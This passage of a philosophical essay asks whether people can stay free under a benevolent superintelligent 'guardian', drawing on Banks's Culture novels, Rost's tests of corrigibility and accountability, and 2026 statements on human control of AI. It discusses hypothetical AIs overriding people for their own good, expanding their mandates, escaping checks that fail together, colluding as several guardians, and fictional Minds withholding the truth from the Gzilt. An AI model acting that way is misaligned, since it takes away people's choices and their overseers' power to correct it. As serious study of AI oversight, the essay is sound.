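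If the sailor became the guardian's equal, the guardian would no longer be unbeatable, so a guardian that offers people real equality is offering to give up that position. Smaller improvements would not make people its equals. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) explains the philosopher Nicholas Agar's distinction between moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to about the highest level people can now reach, and radical enhancement, which goes far beyond it. Agar supports the first and rejects the second. A sailor with Einstein's intellect who lived to 122, as Jeanne Calment did, would be only moderately enhanced, and the guardian could lock the harbour as easily as before.

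### How the Gzilt leave

*The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), Banks's last Culture novel, follows a people called the Gzilt in the final weeks before they Sublime. Banks told Roberts (2014) that Subliming means leaving the matter-based universe for a state of pure energy in the hidden dimensions that string theory describes, and denied that it was religious. In *The Hydrogen Sonata Forum*, Banks (2012) called it "just another mode of existence" and said it obeys the laws of physics, including some that people on Earth haven't discovered.

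The Gzilt decide by referendum to Sublime, but the vote itself does not make anyone Sublime. According to The Culture Wiki, a fan encyclopedia, objects called Presences appear once a civilisation really wants to Sublime. Each biological person must then voluntarily say "I Sublime" three times near a Presence. Everyone must go within the same hour, or the first to leave will have changed too much for the last to join them. More than 99.9 per cent of the Gzilt go. Vyr Cossont, the musician at the centre of the novel, stays behind while aliens scavenge what the others have left.

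A Mind can Sublime alone and remain itself. *Excession*, an earlier novel, mentions individuals and small groups leaving the Culture this way all the time, but in *The Hydrogen Sonata* an ordinary person who Sublimes alone "evaporates", losing her separate existence without exactly dying. Only a very complex mind or a whole society seems able to keep its identity after Subliming. The sailor therefore could not escape a guardian by Subliming alone and still be herself. Her whole society would have to go with her, and if it decided to go when she wanted to stay, she would lose it.

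Hardly anyone returns from Subliming. Martín Alegre (2013) notes in *Space Opera Beyond Space* that the few who do are confused and can say little except that it was "wonderful". They lose most of what they had become and recover it only by Subliming again. People who are still deciding therefore can't get a useful description from those who have returned.

The Gzilt also vote without knowing that their holy book was a sociological experiment by scholars of an older species. The book correctly predicted their technology and encouraged them to think of themselves as a chosen people. An ambitious politician has people killed to keep its origin secret until the Gzilt have Sublimed. A group of Culture Minds discovers the truth and keeps quiet too. Martín Alegre points out that the Gzilt might have Sublimed anyway, but they never had the chance to decide with the facts. The Minds' silence is the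 more awkward example for anyone who trusts a guardian, because the Minds wish the Gzilt well and still decide what the Gzilt should know before making a choice they can hardly undo.

The Culture could have Sublimed up to 8,000 years earlier, as Norman notes in *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*. It stays partly out of curiosity, but mainly because the Sublimed, despite their power, let tyrants and genocides go unchecked. Banks told Roberts that the Culture was forgoing Subliming "for a while at least" in order to improve the universe, and called it ultimately "a selfish act". In *Look to Windward*, perfect AIs always Sublime, so the Culture deliberately builds its Minds with flaws, which is partly why people still have Minds to look after them.

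### Yudkowsky's complaint about the Minds

Yudkowsky thinks the Culture's people ought to grow into Minds over time, becoming the Minds' equals without leaving the universe. In his essay *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he complains that they never seem to get any cleverer, and that they choose to die after about four hundred years. When they ask a Mind for something, the Mind provides it instead of telling them to work it out for themselves.

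Yudkowsky compares the Culture to C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children fight the White Witch with the help of Aslan, a great lion who defeats her and could have led the army without them. The Culture's humans likewise take pride in helping less fortunate civilisations, although a Mind could do that work better and faster. He imagines the same wealth, health and freedom without any Minds to take the role of "main character", and asks whether people wouldn't prefer that.

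This differs from the complaint about domination, because the Minds would make people's efforts unnecessary even if they could never override anyone. One commenter on the essay replies with a scene from *Look to Windward*, in which a composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. It could, but it tells him that this takes nothing away from his achievement, just as people still climb mountains they could reach by helicopter. Another commenter mentions that people still play chess. These are good replies for the sailor, whose voyage is worth making because it is hard for *her*, but they are less help to a doctor, who wants her patients to recover and ought to step aside for anyone who can cure more of them.

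Banks told Kirkus Reviews in 2012 that there was no point in competing with machines, and advised, "Just be good at being human". He suspected that much of transhumanism, the movement to transform people through technology, was egotism, though he was prepared to be proved wrong. But someone could want equality without being vain. The sailor, for example, may not mind that the guardian is cleverer than she is, but still not want it to be able to lock the harbour.

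Yudkowsky wants people to grow at a "eudaimonic" rate, meaning a pace at which growing is itself part of a good life, rather than become Minds overnight. Until they have decided what sort of future to create, he would rather any superintelligence had no conscious experience, so that it would not be a new person who could rival them. But by Pettit's standard, an unconscious machine that reliably pursues goals is still an agent, and it could still dominate people as their guardian.

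### If someone races ahead

The commenter Zubon objected that among billions of people, somebody would want to become a Mind immediately. That person could then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary, which was the original complaint about the Minds. Zubon thought it would be "an odd moral stance" to hold people back because their neighbours weren't ready for anyone so clever.

Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could fence off people who grew too fast, or slow down their experience of time. Suppose Ann's abilities double every 50 years and Beth's double every five. After 50 years, Ann is twice as capable, and Beth is 1,024 times as capable. If the superintelligence runs Beth's mind at a tenth of normal speed, her abilities also double only once in 50 years, and the two stay equal. But Beth then lives through only five years while Ann lives through 50. They can hardly remain friends,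 because Beth misses nine-tenths of what Ann says and does.

Later commenters worried that people growing at different speeds would split into groups unable to mix, and that people would alter themselves in a race to the bottom. If the machine allowed different speeds, those who began ahead or grew fastest might form a permanent upper caste, but if it kept everyone at the same level, nobody could stand out.

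Fencing people off seems kinder than slowing them down, since Beth could grow as fast as she liked somewhere else. In 1929, the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined humanity splitting similarly, with one part developing "a fully balanced humanity" and the other exploring what lay beyond. But the fence would have to hold after Beth became a Mind, so only something at least as powerful as she is could maintain it.

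Another commenter defends the Minds on similar grounds, arguing that people who seek glory through war have destroyed many civilisations and that humans need something like the Minds to protect them from one another. Beth makes this argument stronger, because the guardian is assumed to be benevolent and she is not. But people also need the police to protect them from one another, and can still insist on the power to dismiss the chief of police.

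### Whether she survives the change

Someone who wants to become the guardian's equal has to survive the change. Banks writes that some people in the Culture have their personalities transcribed into AIs and "die happy feeling they continue to exist elsewhere", but he doesn't say whether they are right.

Suppose the guardian copies the sailor's memories and character into a new Mind without harming her. She is still on the quay, the guardian can still lock the harbour, and somebody else has become its equal. If the guardian destroyed her body during the copying, she would no longer be there to object, but it is hard to see how that would make the new Mind any more *her*.

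Gradual growth avoids this problem because there is only ever one of her. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is a person's psychological connection to someone in the future, through things like memories, intentions and character. Direct connections fade, but they can overlap like the fibres of a rope, so that each year is closely connected to the next. Suppose the sailor keeps 99 per cent of her connections each year. After 70 years about half of the original ones remain, and after 400 years less than 2 per cent. The Mind she has become then has very little in common with the woman she was, even though the chain of overlapping connections never broke.

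A person can survive enormous change. An old woman may have little in common with the four-year-old she once was, but nobody thinks the four-year-old died. The old woman still has a human mind, though, and Fetlińska observes that the Minds often work in drastically different ways from humans. Comparing the sailor to a growing child may therefore make the change sound more familiar than it is.

Even if she survives, she may lose her reason for wanting to be free. She might see no point in a voyage she could already picture in detail, especially if she could replace her body after a shipwreck. The better-informed woman whose wishes would count under Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition might feel the same way.

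### Choosing what she cannot imagine

It is also unclear how she could decide. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people things they could not have learned beforehand and also change what they care about. She calls these transformative experiences. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience* discusses Paul's example of someone deciding whether to become a vampire. That person can't compare the two lives, because only vampires know what being a vampire is like.

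Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply this to enhancement. They argue that a person can choose rationally by her own values only if she knows enough about the outcome and how it would suit her. A transformative experience withholds that information until afterwards, and some enhancements would be transformative, so it may be impossible in principle to choose them rationally. They contrast this with learning to swim, where a beginner doesn't know what swimming feels like but can find out enough to decide by watching other people.

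The guardian could tell the sailor that she would be delighted to be a Mind. But her delight would depend on values that the change had given her, just as the steered woman's love of her garden depends on the steering. The sailor could believe this prediction and still not know whether she has good reason now to become someone who would enjoy being a Mind.

Chang argues in *Transformative Choices* that cases like Paul's pose no special difficulty for standard theories of rational choice. People certainly don't always need to know what something feels like to choose sensibly. They can decide against being eaten by a shark without imagining it in detail. The sailor might likewise become a Mind because she doesn't want anyone to have power over her, whatever being a Mind is like. Paul's argument is a much greater problem for someone who wants to become a Mind because she expects to enjoy it.

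Blackford thinks people probably have to choose by their present values, which usually leave some room for change. He doubts this fully solves the problem for a change as drastic as radical enhancement, and sees some reason to proceed in steps. The sailor could double her memory, live with the result for ten years and then decide whether to continue. She would have chances to stop, but each step would change the person judging the next. She could approve of every step and still become something she would have rejected at the start.

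A short trial might not leave her free to go back, either. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) begins with George Berkeley's remark that anyone who knew what it was to be an angel for an hour would return even to the brightest throne on earth with loathing. If being a Mind is like that, an hour's trial would answer her question but also make her loathe the human life she had meant to compare it with.

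Her ignorance would not entitle the guardian to make the decision for her. *Who are you?* describes an ideal of autonomy under which only the person herself should make a choice that will change the course of her life, when morality permits either option. The guardian should tell her what it can and make clear that it cannot tell her everything.

### Who controls the gate

The guardian has a better reason to refuse people who would endanger others. A man who wants to be worshipped as a god could do far more harm as a Mind than he could with a starship. The Culture follows a rule that the more people want power, the less access to it they should have. This rule would exclude him, but it might also exclude the sailor, who wants power so that she can stop the guardian from interfering with her. It would be fairer to judge people by what they want the power for.

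Mill's principle would allow the guardian to refuse to make someone its equal in order to protect other people, but not merely because she might regret the change. To protect them, it would have to refuse dangerous applicants before they had harmed anyone. The Culture can wait until someone commits murder before assigning a slap-drone to prevent another, but there may be nobody able to stop a new Mind from committing more crimes after its first.

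Even a careful test could let tyrants through. Suppose 10,000 people apply, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming a tyrant. If the guardian admits them all, it should expect about ten tyrants, and the chance of getting none is about one in 22,000. It could therefore justifiably refuse them all, even though each applicant had a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe. The danger would be smaller if thousands of decent Minds already existed and could together restrain a bad one. This makes the first applicants the hardest to admit safely, but nobody will become the guardian's equal if it never takes that risk.

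The guardian may also have trouble judging applicants fairly, even though it isn't trying to protect its position. Suppose the sailor says she wants to become a Mind so she can keep every harbour open. The guardian believes some people will drown if she succeeds, so it could sincerely conclude that she is a danger to others, when she only intends to let them take their own risks.

Banks imagines gatekeepers who behave much worse. Some of the Chelgrians, the species whose civil war the Minds accidentally started, have Sublimed. They run a heaven for their dead and decide who may enter. In *Look to Windward*, Chelgrians plotting revenge believe the gatekeepers will not admit the war dead until an equal number of Culture citizens have died. The gatekeepers were once ordinary Chelgrians, and they evidently still want revenge even though they have become far more powerful.

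### Those who stay human

Many people might not want to become Minds even if the guardian let them. Agar believes that anyone who fully understood radical enhancement would prefer to stay much as they are. The chance to become the guardian's equal might still protect such people, as the right to stand for election seems to protect citizens who never use it.

A citizen who never stands for office is protected mostly by her ability to vote, go to court and help remove the people in power, all of which she can do even if she would be bad at their jobs. If she stood and won, she would still be the same person in office, and she would return to ordinary life when her term ended. The guardian's subject has none of these protections while she remains human, and to get them she has to become a different kind of being, perhaps permanently.

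The position of Jews in early nineteenth-century Prussia was closer to hers. The law barred them from many public posts unless they converted to Christianity. The poet Heinrich Heine, who was baptised in 1825, called the certificate of baptism an entry ticket to European culture. But the option to convert did not give equal rights to those who kept their religion.

Being able to become a Mind, and so the guardian's equal, would give the sailor some control if she could do it instantly, because the guardian could then keep her in harbour only while she chose to remain human. But growing into a Mind at a comfortable pace might take centuries, and the guardian could refuse to let her begin. Even if she could change instantly, she would put up with a locked harbour if she valued being human more than sailing, just as people put up with a great deal from the guardian when life outside its care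 is much worse.

The option of becoming the guardian's equal, then, barely reduces domination for people who stay human. The guardian can still lock the harbour, and they can't stop it. The option does more to answer Kolodny's complaint about inferiority, because nobody has to spend her whole life in the lower rank she was born into, but the hierarchy remains.

If other people take the route, the sailor's position could get worse. Once her neighbour Beth is a Mind, Beth can lock the harbour too. Beth might instead use her power to keep it open, a kind of help the departed Gzilt can't give Cossont. But the sailor would be relying on Beth's goodwill as well as the guardian's, with no more control over Beth than over the guardian.

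## Whether a guardian's power can be limited or held to account

If the sailor can't rise to the guardian's level, people could try to reduce the guardian's power instead. So far, only the guardian's character has kept the harbour open. The guardian's makers might have built it so that it cannot want to close the harbour, or it might lack the means to do so. Or people might be able to remove it if it closed the harbour.

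| Limit | What the sailor relies on | Is she still dominated, on Pettit's account? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will not override her | Its character | Yes | None unless it changes its mind |
| It cannot want to | Its design | Open to dispute | Nobody can correct a badly designed limit |
| It is unable to | Its lack of means | No | It may be unable to rescue her |
| People can remove it if it does | Other people | Not if they share control equally | People must be able to live without it |

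A guardian that only ran a weather service couldn't physically stop a sailor from leaving harbour, though it might still find the one argument that would change her mind. But much of what lets a guardian help people also lets it interfere with them. A ship that can rescue the sailor at sea can also block the harbour mouth, so taking away the guardian's power to stop her may also take away its power to rescue her.

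Making the guardian removable keeps it useful, but the sailor can't remove it alone. If her neighbours think it was right to keep her ashore, they won't vote it out for her sake. She would also need something like a court, where one person with a good case can win against popular opinion. And if the town gets its food and medicine from the guardian, perhaps no one will be willing to give those up to dismiss it over one locked harbour.

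### A guardian that cannot want to

Sparrow distinguishes an AI that will never want to harm people from one designed so that it cannot want to. He thinks only the second would preserve human freedom, and he doubts that engineers could build a superintelligence that way.

The sailor needs a stricter limit than that, because the guardian doesn't want to harm her, and if it locked the harbour, it would do so out of kindness. Its makers would have to build it so that it could not want to overrule her, even for her own good.

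Sparrow's doubt about whether such a limited machine would still be an agent matters little here. Luck's reply implies that agents can lack some desires, and this guardian would lack only the desire to run competent adults' lives for them. If Sparrow were right that it was no longer an agent, the sailor would have less to complain about, because on Pettit's account only agents dominate, so a tide that keeps her in harbour does not dominate her.

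Sparrow argues that people would still be subject to the whims of a merely reliable AI because "if it wanted to 'eat' us, it could". This is less clearly domination if the AI can't want to. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological horror of red sweets, which remind him of drops of blood. The man would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he can't choose to, so it is odd to say that he can take one. Similarly, a guardian that could lock the harbour if it wanted to might still be unable to lock it, because it can't want to.

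Republican political theorists will be suspicious of the claim that a guardian could never bring itself to abuse its power, because people have always said the same of kind slave masters. Usually they mean only that the master hasn't used the whip yet. A bad harvest or a new wife might end his kindness, and the slave would then have no protection. If nothing could make the master want to use the whip, the slave would not need protection from it, but he could still object to the master's power to sell him.

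So it matters whether anyone could change what the guardian is able to want. If the guardian could redesign itself, it would remain incapable of wanting to lock the harbour only as long as it chose to. If its engineers could redesign it, they could get the harbour locked, so the sailor would be under their power. She is free of both the guardian's power and the engineers' only if the limit is permanent. The guardian could then still lock the harbour if it wanted to, but it could never want to, so she would have no reason to plan around being stopped.

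A permanent limit has its own danger. Sparrow warns that locking in an AI's motives makes it more likely that its fixed idea of people's interests will differ from their own. Suppose the makers design the guardian so that it can never want to override anyone over eighteen. Two centuries later, people live to 500 and are still childish at thirty. The guardian lets reckless thirty-year-olds put to sea, and nobody can correct its definition of an adult.

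The sailor would also have trouble finding out which kind of guardian she had. A guardian that can't want to stop her would behave the same for a thousand years as one that has never wanted to. On Pettit's account, she might be free under the first but not the second, and she would have to take the designers' word for which she had.

### Rost's six tests

Making the guardian removable sounds more promising, because it relies on people rather than a design they can't inspect. In April 2026, Rost examined an arrangement like this, in which a superintelligence has a limited official job, such as watching for threats to human survival, and national and local governments keep every other power. Human institutions may suspend, replace or dissolve it, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. Rost assumes that it sincerely tries to do its job, so any failures he finds aren't due to bad motives.

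He applies six tests and requires an arrangement to pass all of them. He first tries each test on a human institution that knows more than its overseers, but not so much more that they can't judge its work.

| Test | What it requires | Human comparison | Rost's finding for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | A secret formula in criminal sentencing | Structural failure that needs new theory |
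| Accountability | Overseers can see what it does, question it and penalise it | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | People can contest and control its decisions | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what smaller bodies can't | The EU's "yellow card" | Structural failure that better design might fix |
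| Resilience | Everything else keeps working if it fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

A structural failure, for Rost, comes from the gap in ability itself, so it would appear however engineers built the system.

Even among humans, a formal limit on power may work only when the powerful have other reasons to give way. Under the European Union's yellow card procedure, national parliaments can object that the EU is taking on something they could handle themselves. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposed law on collective action by workers, and the European Commission withdrew it. But the Commission could legally have gone ahead, and it said it withdrew the proposal because governments didn't support it.

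Rost expects a superintelligence's mandate to grow in three ways. Legislatures may give it more work because it did the last job well, it may exceed its powers in an emergency and win approval afterwards, or it may argue that it can't do its job without taking on the next one. For example, a town could let the guardian forecast storms, then inspect boats because unsafe boats make the forecasts less useful, and then license sailors. By voting for each step, the town would have given the guardian control over who can sail.

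### Opaque and incomprehensible reasons

*State v. Loomis* (2016), a sentencing case, shows why Rost thinks legitimacy needs new theory. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a formula that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, as long as they received warnings about its limitations. Its developer kept the workings secret. Rost calls such reasoning opaque, because it is hidden but people could follow it if they saw it. He calls reasoning incomprehensible if human minds couldn't follow it even with full access. A judge's 200-page opinion is neither, since a patient reader can follow its reasoning and dispute it.

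Better tools for inspecting AI systems might fix opacity, but Rost doesn't think they would fix incomprehensibility. He expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible because its advantage comes from thinking in ways people can't. If it limited itself to reasoning that people could follow, it would lose much of that advantage.

This seems too pessimistic about some decisions. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. If the guardian tells the sailor that a bolt in her keel has cracked, she can look at the bolt, even if she can't follow how the guardian knew. She can't check a prediction that her voyage will make her family unhappy in thirty years in the same way. So incomprehensible reasoning does the most damage where people can't test the conclusion separately. Rost himself suggests confining a superintelligence to matters where people can judge the results. He also accepts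 that if its reasoning turned out to be merely opaque, the failure of legitimacy would become a technical problem.

### Why the checks fail together

Rost's most useful finding about the tests is that when one check is weak, the others make up for it. A central bank may explain itself badly, for example, but legislators can still question its governor, and if inflation stays high they can appoint a new one.

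Suppose each of three checks misses one bad decision in five. If the checks fail independently, only one bad decision in 125 gets past all three. But all three rely on overseers who can tell good decisions from bad ones. Overseers who can't will learn nothing from the published records, won't be able to tell a good answer from an evasive one, and won't know when to dismiss anyone. The three checks then fail on the same decisions, and one bad decision in five gets through, the same as with a single check.

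Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on citizens being able to understand a ruler's reasons, judge its performance and contest its decisions. When the ruler is vastly more capable than they are, citizens lose all three abilities at once. Rost considers Raz's account of authority the most promising route to legitimacy. Under that account, people need only check whether they do better by following instructions. But a superintelligence would change the world so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it, and it might be the only one able to tell whether people were measuring the right things.

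A critic could say that Rost's choice of tests guaranteed his result. He takes them from theories of democracy that assume rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, then applies them to something defined as far cleverer than anyone. Rost answers that a rigged set of tests would fail every human institution, whereas under his, central banks do well and the sentencing formula does badly. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but it doesn't answer the critic's objection that a ruler with a very different mind could never pass.

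His other answer is better. He admits the theories' assumptions and asks whether each failure is the fault of the superintelligence or of the theory. Pettit wanted people to be able to contest power, but he never had to explain what contesting a far more intelligent ruler would involve. Rost doesn't explain it either, and says that nobody yet has. His rule that a single failure is enough to reject a proposal is also harsh, since he concedes that real institutions don't pass every test perfectly. His results support the claim that people don't know how to hold a guardian to account more than the claim that it can't be done.

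### Several guardians

Rost considers only a single superintelligence, but he suggests that several with different aims might check one another. They could at least understand each other's reasoning. If one guardian made a mistake about the sailor's boat, another could notice it, and people wouldn't lose everything if one of them broke down.

How several guardians affect the sailor's freedom depends on how many must agree to stop her. Suppose there are five, judging independently, and each has a one-in-ten chance of concluding that it should stop her. If any of them can lock the harbour alone, her chance of being stopped is about 41 per cent. If all five must agree, it is one in 100,000. But five benevolent superintelligences with the same facts might well reach the same conclusion. If they always do, her chance of being stopped is one in ten under either rule, the same as with one guardian.

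Guardians who disagree could later come to agree. The neighbours of Lovett and Pettit's jogger can't safely ask what the others intend, but guardians could compare their intentions instantly. By Lovett and Pettit's own conditions, a group of guardians could therefore dominate the sailor.

Smaller powers have often relied on stronger ones to keep each other in check. Russia, Prussia and Austria each had reason to stop the others from taking over Poland, but between 1772 and 1795 they divided it among themselves. The balance between them had protected Poland only while they preferred that balance to dividing the country.

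Separate powers protect citizens within a democracy, where courts, parliaments and police restrain one another. James Madison defended that arrangement in 1788, but he thought the main control on a government was its dependence on the people, with the separation of powers as an extra precaution. Several guardians would provide that precaution, but they would not depend on the people. Having several would usefully make errors less likely and an override harder to arrange, but whichever coalition of guardians could form would hold the power to override.

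People would gain real control if the guardians needed them. If two equally strong guardians disagreed and human support could decide the outcome, each would have a reason to win people over. But human support is unlikely to add much to a superintelligence's strength, so it would probably be decisive only if the guardians had agreed to let it decide. People would then be relying on the guardians to keep that agreement.

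### A guardian that ties its own hands

A benevolent guardian might accept that people have reason to object to its power, and give some of it up. Hobbes doubted that a ruler could limit its own power by making rules for itself. He argued that someone who can bind himself can also release himself, so "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". A guardian that passes a law against locking harbours can repeal it, so the sailor still has to rely on the guardian's character.

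A guardian that destroys its means of intervening is more constrained than one that only decides not to use them, because it can't restore them instantly. Suppose it dismantles everything it could use to stop a boat, and rebuilding would take a year. A sailor who then leaves on a four-month voyage is free of its power for that voyage, even if it changes its mind the same afternoon. She isn't free of it for life, since the guardian could start rebuilding while she is away and nobody could prevent it. But people would see it rebuilding, which would give them more warning than they would get of a change of mind.

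A guardian that gave up its power to override people would also give up rescues, and possibly the ability to stop a war. If it cares about drowning sailors, it has a serious reason not to bind itself, and people who want to be rescued may object if it does. It could try to give up only the capabilities it needs to override people who endanger nobody else, but it uses the same capabilities for rescues.

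The other method is a mandate that expires. Rost's example is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for no more than six months, to preserve the constitution, not change it. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the office, won his war in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the system worked because a dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered for refusing. The time limit failed when those conditions no longer held. Sulla became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, each after winning a civil war.

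If the guardian promises to step down after twenty years unless people renew its mandate, it will do so. This would give people a real chance to reconsider, and letting a mandate lapse is easier than organising a campaign to end one. But that chance would depend on the guardian keeping its word, because no one could force it to step down.

The same problem affects Pettit's remark in 1997 that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain a republic. He had set out how a republic should curb both private power and its own, and he worried that he had written an unattainable wish-list. The guardian wouldn't take bribes or cling to office as human officials do, but if the republic couldn't dismiss it, citizens would still have a master.

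A ruler could get around Hobbes's objection by giving power to someone else. In Magna Carta, King John let twenty-five barons seize his castles if he broke its terms. He had the Pope annul it within three months, but the barons had an army, and the annulment led to war. A promise limits a ruler when other people can enforce it, so a guardian that wanted to be bound would have to make people strong enough to stop it. It would then no longer be a guardian in the full sense.

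### What developers and governments say

The companies building advanced AI, and at least one government, have begun to say publicly how much control people should keep. Their statements describe intentions for present systems and their successors, and nobody has tested them on a superintelligence.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports OpenAI's warning that a model undermines human agency if it makes up its own mind about what people really want or about society's future. The model may tell a user that they will probably regret sending an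 angry email, but it shouldn't act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts they will eventually make. That rules out giving Fred box B when he has asked for box A. This is also how the guardian treated the sailor when it told her the odds and left the harbour open.

In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as its own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It argues that if models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging morality on everyone's behalf. This reasoning rules out a system like the guardian. But the company still writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which users give instructions. A user who dislikes a boundary can complain or go to a competitor, but can't vote to change it.

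Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Anthropic also warns that some ways of giving AIs high-stakes power could become effectively irrevocable. It wants to avoid such decisions wherever possible "for now", which leaves room for a guardian later.

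People in the AI industry disagree about how much authority humans should keep. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has said that people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but in many cases will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. A spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

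Supporters of handing over decisions point to self-driving cars, which people should use if they prove safer than human drivers. This comparison supports letting a guardian carry out a person's choice more than it supports letting the guardian make that choice. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, and the sailor could likewise happily let the guardian steer her boat through a storm. Whether to sail at all is also a life-critical decision, but if the guardian makes it, the guardian has taken over her choice of destination.

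*Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) reports the blogger Scott Alexander's view that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, people should simply ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many in the industry expect machines to take control but don't welcome it. He says they agree "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

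The British government has taken the firmest position. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He read out a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute told him that companies are using AI to build their next models and that how far this will go is highly uncertain (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree in 2027 to the Manchester Compact, which would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

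Forbidding a guardian "always" is much stronger than forbidding one "for now". The ban would apply even if the guardian were certainly good and everyone alive had voted for it. This protects later generations from a decision they couldn't reverse, but it also stops them from choosing a guardian themselves.

Burnham's principle doesn't specify which humans should be in control. If a single government could direct a superintelligence, humans would still control AI, but the sailor would need that government's permission to leave the harbour. She would be better off than under the guardian only if she and her neighbours could vote the government out, or take it to court, without the superintelligence stopping them.
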